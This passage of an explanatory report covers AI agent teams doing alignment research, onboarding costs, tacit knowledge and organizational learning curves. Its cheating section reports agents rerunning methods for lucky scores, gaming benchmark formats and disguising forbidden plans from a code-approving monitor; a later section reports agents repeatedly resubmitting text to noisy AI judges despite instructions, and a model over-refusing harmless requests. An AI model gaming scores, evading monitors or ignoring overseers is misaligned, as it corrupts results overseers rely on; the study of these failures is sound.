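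For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues tested whether different starting ideas would keep a team varied. They ran three kinds of team seven times each: one with no human idea, one in which all five agents shared an idea, and one in which each agent got a different idea. They measured variety by Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of recent methods that belong to family *i*. With eight families in equal use, *H* is 3 bits, and with only one in use it is zero.

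Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. That lead disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten out of eleven methods come from one family. Their scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

### Why the studies disagree about variety

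In April, agents given different directions progressed faster and reached a higher final score. In August, giving them different ideas made no measurable difference, and across the ten problems the variety of a team's methods didn't correlate with its results. No experiment has isolated why the April and August results differ, but there are several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the April directions kept the team spread out and the August ideas didn't. If so, the August experiment shows that a starting idea's influence soon fades, but not what lasting variety would have done. The form of the guidance may also matter, since the April agents got a vague hint, while the August agents got a full proposal and instructions to implement it faithfully before trying anything else.

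The problems also differed. Researchers had already published workable remedies for jailbreaks, so five agents could all start from the literature and do well. For weak-to-strong supervision, most published methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap, so a team whose agents all started from them had little to build on. This would fit OSRD's practice of running several approaches at once only where the solution was very uncertain.

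The difference between the directed and undirected teams could also be due to chance. Wen and colleagues compared one team of each kind, and repeated runs in the August study varied a good deal.

Most likely, variety helps when there is no good standard method, provided that something maintains the variety. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this with a filter that rejected any proposal an AI judge found too predictable. On sycophancy, the filtered team scored higher than the ordinary team on the benchmark but did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, it matched the ordinary team's benchmark score and was much safer in the audit. With only two cases and opposite audit results, it remains unclear whether maintaining variety helps.

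### Sharing results and reading the literature

Wartime laboratories depended on people passing on what they learned, and the August study includes a small test of how much this matters for agents. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy problem with parts of the setup removed, and compared the best score after 150 methods:

- With everything in place, the team closed 23.3 percent of the gap.
- Without the forum, so that no agent could see another's results, it closed 17.1 percent.
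- With no internet and no literature survey, it closed 20.7 percent.
- With the survey but no internet, it closed 29.4 percent.

The forum appeared to add about six points and the survey nearly nine, each measured in a single run. When the researchers repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps between conditions. Cutting off the internet also appeared to help the team by as much as losing the forum hurt it, which further suggests that these differences may be noise. Chen and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, and it would be a mistake to organize a large AI workforce around it.

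### Cheating in the August study

After the runs, other Claude instances read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

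The 2.4 percent covers only what Claude models recognized as cheating by another Claude model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing when it misbehaves. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of later models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Larger models and a stronger successor

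The ten main runs used small target models and treated one fault at a time. Chen and colleagues also had teams of twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These teams had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once, and they succeeded on both models. The extra time helped little on the larger model, where the winning method came 80 hours before the end and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

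On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers' rules excluded it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safer, and the researchers had added a check for it before the run began.

The last experiment resembles, on a small scale, Carlsmith's plan for aligning AI systems one generation at a time. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI capability. It could write training data but couldn't change the training method.

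The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure is hard to interpret because production training has to address far more than ten faults. The agent also worked directly toward the Petri score used as the final measure, and nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

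### Evidence from other teams

Both studies come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, is the closest thing to an outside replication. It describes three projects that each used four to six Claude agents with a shared record of results and a leaderboard, a setup much like Anthropic's.

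In the first project, the agents' scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team later questioned copies of the agents partway through their work and found that one had spent more than ten submissions on near-duplicates, hoping for a lucky score. In the second, the agents had to plant a hidden behavior in a model so that further training wouldn't remove it. They reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so they devised harder tests and produced a useful result. In the third, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post that AI judges would grade. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judges' scores varied and kept resubmitting the same text. They went back to doing this even after the researchers told them to try something new.

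Arcadia Impact repeated the second and third projects, and the new teams behaved much like the old ones. In the third, the researchers switched to a different Claude model, yet the old and new teams both came up with the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of changes to a popular safety-testing program that Claude had written. A second team of agents may therefore not provide an independent check. The results also suggest that the convergence in Anthropic's studies wasn't peculiar to Anthropic's setup, although every agent in Arcadia's projects was a Claude model too.

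Much AI research has no ready-made score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can't choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognize a failed approach just by improving a score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on long research projects and found that they sometimes reached competitive solutions but didn't consistently repeat their best work, and that real innovation was rare.

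Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is attempting sabotage. They focus on safety assessments, which combine many research results into an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be dangerous. They point out that these results may share hidden errors, partly because the agents share weights and training data. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, and say they chose faults that already had benchmarks partly because work on those faults is safer to automate.

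## Does instant copying remove the cost of bringing in newcomers?

Anthropic's researchers did not have to hire or teach their agents, but they had to build the sandboxes, scoring programs and instructions before a run could start. A human workforce takes longer to start because an employer has to find people and wait for them to arrive, and even experienced recruits then have to learn how the project works. OSRD shortened recruitment by drawing on scientists who were already trained. The time spent learning the project is harder to avoid, and the best-known account of it comes from software.

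### Brooks's law

In the 1960s, Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he generalized this into a rule: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes an example from Brooks's book in which three programmers are running late and their manager is tempted to add six more. Brooks was sure that adding them would produce a worse program, and a later one, than keeping the original three on a new schedule.

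Teaching slows down the three experienced programmers while the other six still get very little done. Newcomers may also introduce bugs that somebody else has to fix.

Newcomers also increase the communication a team needs. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so three programmers have 3 links and nine have 36. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, *Brooks's Law* holds because the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to *n*, while the effort of coordinating it and putting the pieces together grows with the square of *n*.

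Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week, and every two people must talk for half an hour a week to keep each other up to date. In a team of 41, each person spends 20 hours a week talking to the other 40. A 42nd person would add 40 hours of labor but 41 hours of conversation, counting both people's time, so the team would get less done. With 81 people, nobody would have any time left to work. Real organizations avoid this by giving small groups separate parts of a project, which works only if the parts don't depend on each other.

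Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification," and later work has narrowed it. Gordon and Lamb suggested in 1977 that a manager whose project is falling behind should add people early, and more than seem necessary, to make up for the time lost to training. Hsia, Hsu and Kung modeled software projects in 1999 and found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost, but delayed it only when enough tasks had to wait for one another. Steve McConnell argued the same year that the law applies only near the end of a project, and asked how a manager could know when that is. Scott Berkun pointed out in 2006 that the law doesn't account for differences between newcomers, and that a good programmer who already knows the code may need hardly any teaching.

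Copying matters most for Berkun's exception. An employer with one AI worker who knew the project could make as many copies as it had processors to run. Copying helps less with communication. Agents can post to a shared forum instead of talking in pairs, but if every agent reads every post, the total reading still grows with the square of the team's size. Chen and colleagues tested removing the forum, but the results were too noisy to show how much the reading helps.

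### The TEA laser and the atomic bomb

Newcomers can't always teach themselves from a project's documents, because the documents may leave out something they need. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied one such case, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. A Canadian defense laboratory built this gas laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It worked at much higher gas pressure than earlier designs. It cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

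In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several people he spoke to had tried using written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Each successful laboratory had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

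The builders had trouble partly because they didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time considered insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Two others built working lasers without that precision, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape using templates and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminum banister rail.

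Teaching took up the experts' time here too. The most advanced British laboratory became less accessible as answering inquiries became a burden. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to conferences and lectures had stopped his development program for a full year.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of this, because some scientists withheld information. The universities saw one another as competitors, and one researcher admitted to telling the truth but "not the whole truth." But secrecy can't explain why the source laboratories misunderstood their own lasers. Collins also grants that tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see in a new experimental technique.

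Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they argue that the ability to design them could die out along with the people who have it. American designers told them that human judgment was still needed, even with simulation programs of up to a million lines. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and their number was falling.

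They also cite the history of the atomic bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design the United States used at Nagasaki. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project.

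Neither the Soviet nor the British bomb project isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so one might expect them to have brought the missing skills home, unless each had learned only part of what the project needed.

### The case for copying

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies of AI workers will escape these problems. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a Google with a million copies of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." An AI company would have to teach something only once, whereas people spend years teaching one another because they can't copy what is in their brains.

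Patel also argues that copying spreads the cost of training. If a company spends $10 million training a model in some specialty and then runs 10,000 copies, the training costs $1,000 per copy. It could therefore afford to give each copy much deeper expertise than any human employee gets, including close knowledge of every system and codebase the company uses. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. A central model could absorb what all the copies learn, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights.

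Patel is describing future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25 percent confident in this picture. But part of his argument already applies. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy "by impersonal means." They say people can't effectively store or transfer tacit knowledge that way.

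People can't copy a human skill if they can't write it down, but they can copy a model's skill without describing it. Nobody can write out how a model recognizes a badly designed experiment, but anyone who has the file containing its weights can copy whatever ability it has.

### What a copy starts with

A new instance has every skill the model acquired in training, whether or not anyone can explain that skill. It can also start with saved context. An operator could let one instance work on a project for a week, save its notes and a record of its work, and start a hundred more instances with both. This is close to copying an employee who has already settled in, though a model can take in only a limited amount of context at once.

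Copying leaves out anything that is in neither the weights nor the saved context. This includes unwritten facts about a laboratory, such as why it abandoned a method last spring or which of its tests gives unreliable results. It also includes know-how that never entered the training data. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to show that the work succeeded, but never enough for somebody else to repeat it. A model trained on such articles would lack the details needed to repeat the work, and so would every copy.

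Patel's company could pay to train its model on the company's own systems, but somebody would first have to record what the staff know, and the record would go out of date as the work changed. His central model is meant to solve this problem, on the assumption that an AI workforce can keep improving with experience.

Alignment research has one advantage over laser building, which is that its experiments mostly run on computers, so a laboratory can automatically save every command and result. Laser builders couldn't save the feel of filing an electrode like that. But the saved record still wouldn't explain why a researcher chose one experiment over another.

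### What happens when project knowledge is missing

The best evidence comes from software, where researchers can test whether an agent's work runs correctly. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks from specialized projects whose conventions were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1 percent of the tasks. When the researchers gave it all the existing code that a correct answer depended on, its success rate rose by only about a fifth, to roughly 23 percent. Asking the agent to explore the project and summarize what it found added very little.

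In one task, the agent had to set up a document search system. Its program ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two unwritten conventions. The project inserted each passage of text into a standard template before processing it, and new code had to register its language model in a shared list so that other parts of the program could find it. The agent never looked for either convention, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected it was missing something.

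Jiang and colleagues then had agents practice. They deleted the body of an existing function, asked the agent to rewrite it, and compared how the original and the rewrite behaved on the same inputs. The agent used the differences to write short notes about its mistakes. Whenever an agent later opened related code, the system automatically showed it those notes.

With the notes, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 32.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.0 to 42.8 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two points. A laboratory pays for the practice only once per codebase, which supports Patel's point about spreading costs. But the working code already contained this knowledge, even though nobody had put it into words, and the deleted function served as an answer key, which researchers trying something for the first time don't have.

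A human newcomer can also ask questions. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gave agents vague requirements for software projects and a simulated user to question. The best agent scored 38.2 percent. GPT-5.5 discovered more of the missing requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall. Asking good questions evidently wasn't enough, because the agents also had trouble building what the user wanted.

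In workplaces, the agent may have nobody to ask. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists inaccessible tacit knowledge as one of six main challenges, based on interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents and a survey of 80 more. Teams respond by writing what they know into rules, guides and instructions, which they test and update alongside the code.

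### When written instructions help

Such instructions can help a great deal. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills," folders of written procedures that sometimes include scripts and examples. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, skills that people had selected raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models learn more about the last two in training. Short, focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

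When the agents wrote their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Some never found the files they had written, some diverted needed effort from the task to the writing, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, likewise found that procedures agents wrote for themselves rarely improved accuracy.

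People don't have to write all the documentation, and testing the instructions seems to matter more than who writes them. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method that reached 60.7 percent on SkillsBench and beat the human-selected skills. The method accepted a correction only if an agent using the revised skill made progress on the problem it was meant to fix.

Other studies found almost no benefit from written context. Many software projects now include a file, often named AGENTS.md, that introduces the project to coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compared four agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and files written by AI models lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-written files also raised the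 cost of running the agents by 23 percent on average, and the developers' files raised it for all four agents.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Khatri examined tasks the agents had narrowly failed and found mistakes, such as a bug in an otherwise complete solution, that no fact in the file would have prevented. One warning did seem useful. In a project whose full set of tests took over 20 minutes, Claude ran the full set less often when the file warned that it was slow, and finished about 24 percent sooner, though this comparison covered only five tasks.

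These results can be reconciled by comparing what the agents were told. The AGENTS.md files often described how a project was organized, which an agent could find out by reading the code. Gloaguen and colleagues had also rewritten every task description to specify precisely what the program should do, so much of the missing knowledge was already in the assignment. Jiang and colleagues supplied facts that the agents needed and couldn't easily find. A useful briefing therefore has to contain information that the project's files don't already show, which is close to Gloaguen and colleagues' advice.

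### A hundred recruits and a hundred instances

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory with 20 experienced researchers, each working 40 hours a week, hires 100 recruits at once. For the first 12 weeks, each recruit produces nothing useful and needs five hours of mentoring a week. Mentoring therefore takes up 500 of the experienced researchers' 800 weekly hours, and over the 12 weeks the laboratory completes 90 person-weeks of research instead of 240.

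From week 13, the project has 120 productive researchers and catches up within a week and a half, ignoring the time spent on communication. Hiring makes the project later if the deadline falls before then, as Brooks warned, but is clearly worthwhile if the deadline is a year away.

Suppose the laboratory uses 100 AI instances instead, and its staff spend 300 hours writing and testing a briefing. Five people could finish this in a week and a half, and all the instances could then start on the same day. Since mentoring takes 60 hours per recruit, the briefing takes less staff time for any group of more than five. Mentoring a thousand recruits would take 60,000 hours, but the same 300-hour briefing could be used for a thousand instances. Each instance would still need computing time to read it.

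Mistakes also spread differently. Suppose that anyone explaining the project has a 5 percent chance of getting one important fact wrong, and that 20 mentors each teach five recruits and err independently. On average, five of the 100 recruits will learn the fact wrong. At least one mentor will make the mistake 64 percent of the time, but all 20 will almost never make it, so recruits can find the error by comparing notes.

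If every instance gets a single briefing with the same 5 percent chance of error, an average of five in 100 are still misinformed. But now there is a 95 percent chance that every instance has the right information and a 5 percent chance that none does. If the briefing is wrong, no instance has a different version that would reveal the error.

The instances would probably act on the error, too. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used one programming tool 1.6 times per task when the project's file mentioned it, and almost never when the file didn't. Omissions would also reach every copy. When a hundred recruits ask questions, their mentors learn what they forgot to explain, but Jiang and colleagues' agent didn't notice that anything was missing.

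Staff can correct a mistake in a briefing once for all the instances, although they may have to redo any work that relied on the mistake. They can also test the briefing on a few instances before starting the rest.

### From mentoring to documentation

The onboarding lesson holds for AI instances, except that each extra newcomer doesn't take more time to teach. Brooks's warning about adding people late to a project is therefore much weaker for a laboratory with a good briefing.

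Someone still has to pass the project's knowledge on to newcomers, and with AI instances this means writing it down before they start. A mentor can work out what to explain as human recruits run into trouble, but a thousand instances can do a lot of misguided work before anyone notices a gap in their briefing. A laboratory that expects to expand this way should therefore record its failed experiments, unusual conventions and reasons for decisions as it goes. In alignment research, this work would fall to the few experts whose time is already scarce, although agents could draft and test the documents.

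Staff can't document what they haven't noticed, such as the importance of a transformer's inductance. Instances would have to learn these things by practicing on tasks where their mistakes show up, as they did when they rewrote existing functions. Where alignment research has no clear test of success, such practice would teach them much less.

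## Do AI workforces improve with experience as human organizations do?

People and organizations usually get better at a job the more they do it. Anyone planning to use a large research workforce for several years therefore has to guess how much it will improve. The best-known evidence comes from factories, where output is easy to count.

### Wright's learning curve

In 1936, T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs showing that airframes became cheaper to build as a factory's total output grew. Economists usually write the relationship as

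cost of the *n*th unit = *a* · *n*⁻ᵇ

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* determines how quickly costs fall. Doubling the output multiplies the unit cost by 2⁻ᵇ. When *b* is about 0.32, this comes to 0.8, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by a fifth. Engineers call this an 80 percent curve, and early aircraft assembly roughly followed it.

If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 22,700. The savings slow down as production continues. After the hundredth plane, the factory has to build another hundred to cut the hours per plane by another fifth.

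Wright's formula relates cost to output but doesn't explain why they are related. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it. A factory that has built more planes has also had more time to buy better machines.

### What the Liberty shipbuilders learned

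American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Output per worker rose so much that economists came to treat the program as a classic case of learning by doing.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records from Calship, one of the largest yards. He found that output per worker rose along with capital, such as machinery, per worker. Quality fell, as measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. Together, the changes in capital, quality, technology, and how fully the yard used its capacity accounted for "virtually all" of the increase in output per worker. In the version he published in 2001, Thompson attributed only part of the increase to these factors.

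Across wartime production, roughly half of the fall in costs was associated with growing experience and the other half with the passage of time, regardless of how much a producer had made. Plants already running close to capacity improved the most when orders surged, apparently because they had to find ways to cope.

### Whether organizations forget

Wright's formula treats experience as permanent, so a yard that built a hundred ships ten years ago should be as efficient as one that finished its hundredth yesterday. To test this, economists let experience wear off:

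*K*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ + *q*ₜ

Here *K* is the stock of experience, *q* is the month's output, and *δ* is the share of experience that disappears each month. At a steady rate of output, *K* levels off at *q*/*δ*. A yard that builds ten ships a month and loses 20 percent of its experience monthly levels off at fifty ships' worth. If it loses only 5 percent, it levels off at two hundred. On an 80 percent curve, those two extra doublings make each ship 36 percent cheaper.

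The size of *δ* therefore matters a great deal, but estimates for the wartime shipyards differ widely. The blogger kingcnut reports in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that knowledge decayed by 15 to 25 percent a month, and that Peter Thompson later estimated 3 to 6 percent. At 6 percent, an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, and at 3 percent in nearly two. But in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson used National Archives data to account for changes in what the yards were building, and found that the rate "may well be zero."

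Aircraft production has led to a similar dispute. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that the simple learning curve didn't fit data on Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, and that a model in which experience depreciates fitted much better. He also found that only some of a firm's experience carried over to the next generation of an aircraft. Other economists, whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, studied strikes at the plants making the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Supervisors and managers filled in for the production workers, who had time to forget. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal.

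Staff turnover may cause forgetting, since people take what they know with them, but an organization can keep a good deal of knowledge outside any one person's head. Chicago Booth describes a study by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson of a car plant that had just reorganized its production. Defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, having watched the first shift work for a week, and it didn't begin with a high defect rate. Its workers benefited from a production line that other people had already corrected.

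### From factories to research

A shipyard builds nearly the same ship again and again. Research has no comparable standard unit, because a laboratory needs to make each discovery only once and the next problem is different. Researchers may also solve the easier problems first, in which case each new finding can take more work even as they become more skilled.

Experience often transfers poorly between products in manufacturing as well. Makers of memory chips cut their costs by about 20 percent with each doubling of output between 1974 and 1992, but experience with one generation of chips had a detectable effect on the next in only two of seven cases.

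Learning curves apply best to the repetitive parts of research, such as preparing data, setting up training runs and building tests. OSRD had two penicillin programs, and the successful one was closer to this kind of work. Alignment research includes plenty of repetitive work, but a laboratory that gets much faster at running experiments may be no better at deciding which to run.

### Why an AI instance starts over

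Human researchers learn by doing research, but an AI model's weights change when its developer trains it, not when it is run. During a session, an instance can use anything in its context, including its earlier mistakes, but the next session starts with the same weights and whatever context the operator supplies.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, expresses this in an equation:

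(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* represents the weights; *s* is everything the surrounding software saves, such as notes; *e* is new experience; and *U* is the procedure for learning from it. If the weights are fixed, *θ*ₙ₊₁ = *θ*ₙ, and only *s* can improve.

An organization that uses AI instances has four substitutes for the learning that human staff do on the job:

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it can lose | How fast it works |
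|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Facts and advice that an instance wrote down | Anything unwritten, and details that a summary leaves out | From the next session |
| Shared forums and code | Results and working programs, available to other instances | Reasons for decisions, and failures that nobody posts | As soon as another instance reads or runs them |
| Further training | New skills and habits, in every copy of the new weights | Older abilities | After someone collects examples, trains the model and tests it |
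| Replacement by a newer model | Saved notes and code, if they still suit the new model | Training given only to the old model, and workarounds for its weaknesses | At once when the model arrives, which may take months |

### How well saved experience works

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems improve by using their own earlier work. They gave each system a series of related problems, then compared its scores with those it got when it met every problem afresh. Their main measure was

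normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent.

One of the six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, where prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, a change to the database renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of that knowledge wrong.

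Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain across the six tasks, 25.4 percent. It kept the full record of earlier problems in its context and used no special memory software. With GPT-5.4, the same approach gained 20.1 percent, and Mem0, a program that automatically saves and retrieves memories, gained 20.2 percent. ACE, a program that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 percent and cost more than three times as much to run.

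Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck to wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. The best system improved clearly at forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals, but barely at all on software, poker or epidemiology. The epidemiology task was probably the closest of the six tasks to research. Agents had to find a pattern across medical studies that contained misleading correlations. Experts had confirmed that the pattern was learnable, but none of the systems learned it.

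*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested newer models than that study did on 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and reusable procedures from one job to the next. In one job, an agent has to compare two versions of a computer chip's design, diagnose a bug, adapt a fix, recheck the chip's security, and write up the faults for customers.

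The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the jobs. Feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points. The grading is strict, because an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, and if it fails an assignment, all the later ones in that job count as failures. A pass rate reflects both a model's initial ability and how much it learns, so 47.7 percent isn't comparable with the gain of 25.4 percent.

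Some newer models seem to make better use of notes. When Anthropic had models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to saved files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. That is only one game, and a stronger model isn't always a better learner. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, although the margins of error overlapped.

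Keeping everything in one endless session isn't a solution either. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that sessions have a limited length and that models attend less reliably to very long contexts. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports a finding by Romain Froger and colleagues that agents become less reliable when nobody resets their environment between tasks. Training the agents on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, and the improvement carried over to tasks they hadn't trained on.

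A large AI workforce has to spread what each instance discovers. Agents in Anthropic's alignment studies did this by posting to a forum and, in the April study, sharing code. Working code is probably safer to share than forum posts, because another instance can run it and see whether it fails. A mistake in a post may go unnoticed, and every post takes up some of the reader's context.

### Putting lessons into the weights

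Further training can teach a model things that are difficult to write down. For instance, a developer might collect records of good and bad experimental designs and train the model to tell them apart. Instances using the new weights would have whatever skill resulted, without looking up a note. An organization that only rents access to a model may not be able to train it this way, since it needs permission from whoever controls the weights.

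The main technical danger is that training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, has been known since 1989. Common remedies include mixing examples from earlier tasks into the new training data, or keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

Researchers are still working on AI that can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method to help language models retain knowledge as they learn more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training, "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton thinks the world is so complex that any model needs to keep learning after its release.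 He has a stake in being right because he cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Training can be fast when the lesson is narrow and someone can measure the result. In Anthropic's August study, for example, an agent corrected much of an early model's bad behavior in less than three days. A lesson about research judgment would take longer to check, because a developer might have to wait months to see whether the model was choosing better experiments.

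### Whether AI organizations forget nothing

Dwarkesh Patel's idea of a central model that absorbs what all its copies learn suggests a bolder claim, that AI organizations will learn faster than human ones because they forget nothing. Saved files don't fade, and no instance retires and takes its knowledge with it. Asawa and colleagues' results partly support this claim, since keeping the full record usually worked at least as well as using software to select what to keep.

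But AI organizations do lose information. A full record eventually becomes too long for a model's context and has to be shortened. In one case, a single rewrite cut an agent's memory from about 18,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the research behind ACE. Keeping a backup can prevent this loss, but it is harder to ensure that an instance finds the right entry among thousands and recognizes when it is out of date. After a database changes, an agent that remembers the old layout perfectly could do worse than one that never saw it.

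The claim also depends on human organizations forgetting a lot. They may forget very little if Thompson is right about the shipyards, and the strike evidence suggests that a firm can keep most of its knowledge while its production workers are away. Perfect memory would then give AI workforces less of an advantage than the claim implies.

More importantly, an AI system can remember an experiment without learning from it. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests had access to its whole history but achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. AI organizations may well learn faster than human ones. If they do, it will probably be because a developer can train a lesson into every copy at once, or because better models keep arriving.

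### A smooth curve and a staircase

On Wright's curve, a human organization improves a little with each unit it produces. An AI workforce that keeps using the same model gains some improvement from its notes and code, probably much of it early on, but the model's underlying ability stays the same. Performance can then jump as soon as a new model replaces the old one.

Suppose a human laboratory runs 100 similar experiments a year and follows an 80 percent learning curve, meaning that the cost of an experiment falls by 20 percent each time the total number of experiments doubles. The cost falls by 20 percent over the second year, 12 percent over the third and 9 percent over the fourth, because each doubling takes longer. Now suppose an AI laboratory gets a new model every six months, and each one cuts the cost of an experiment by 15 percent. Its costs fall by 28 percent every year as long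 as such models keep arriving.

These figures are invented, and real models arrive irregularly and improve more at some tasks than others. But the AI laboratory would get the same savings from new models whether it had run ten experiments or ten thousand. In this respect, a new model is more like the extra machinery at Calship than the practice workers got there. The laboratory's own experience matters mainly through the notes, code and training examples it produces.

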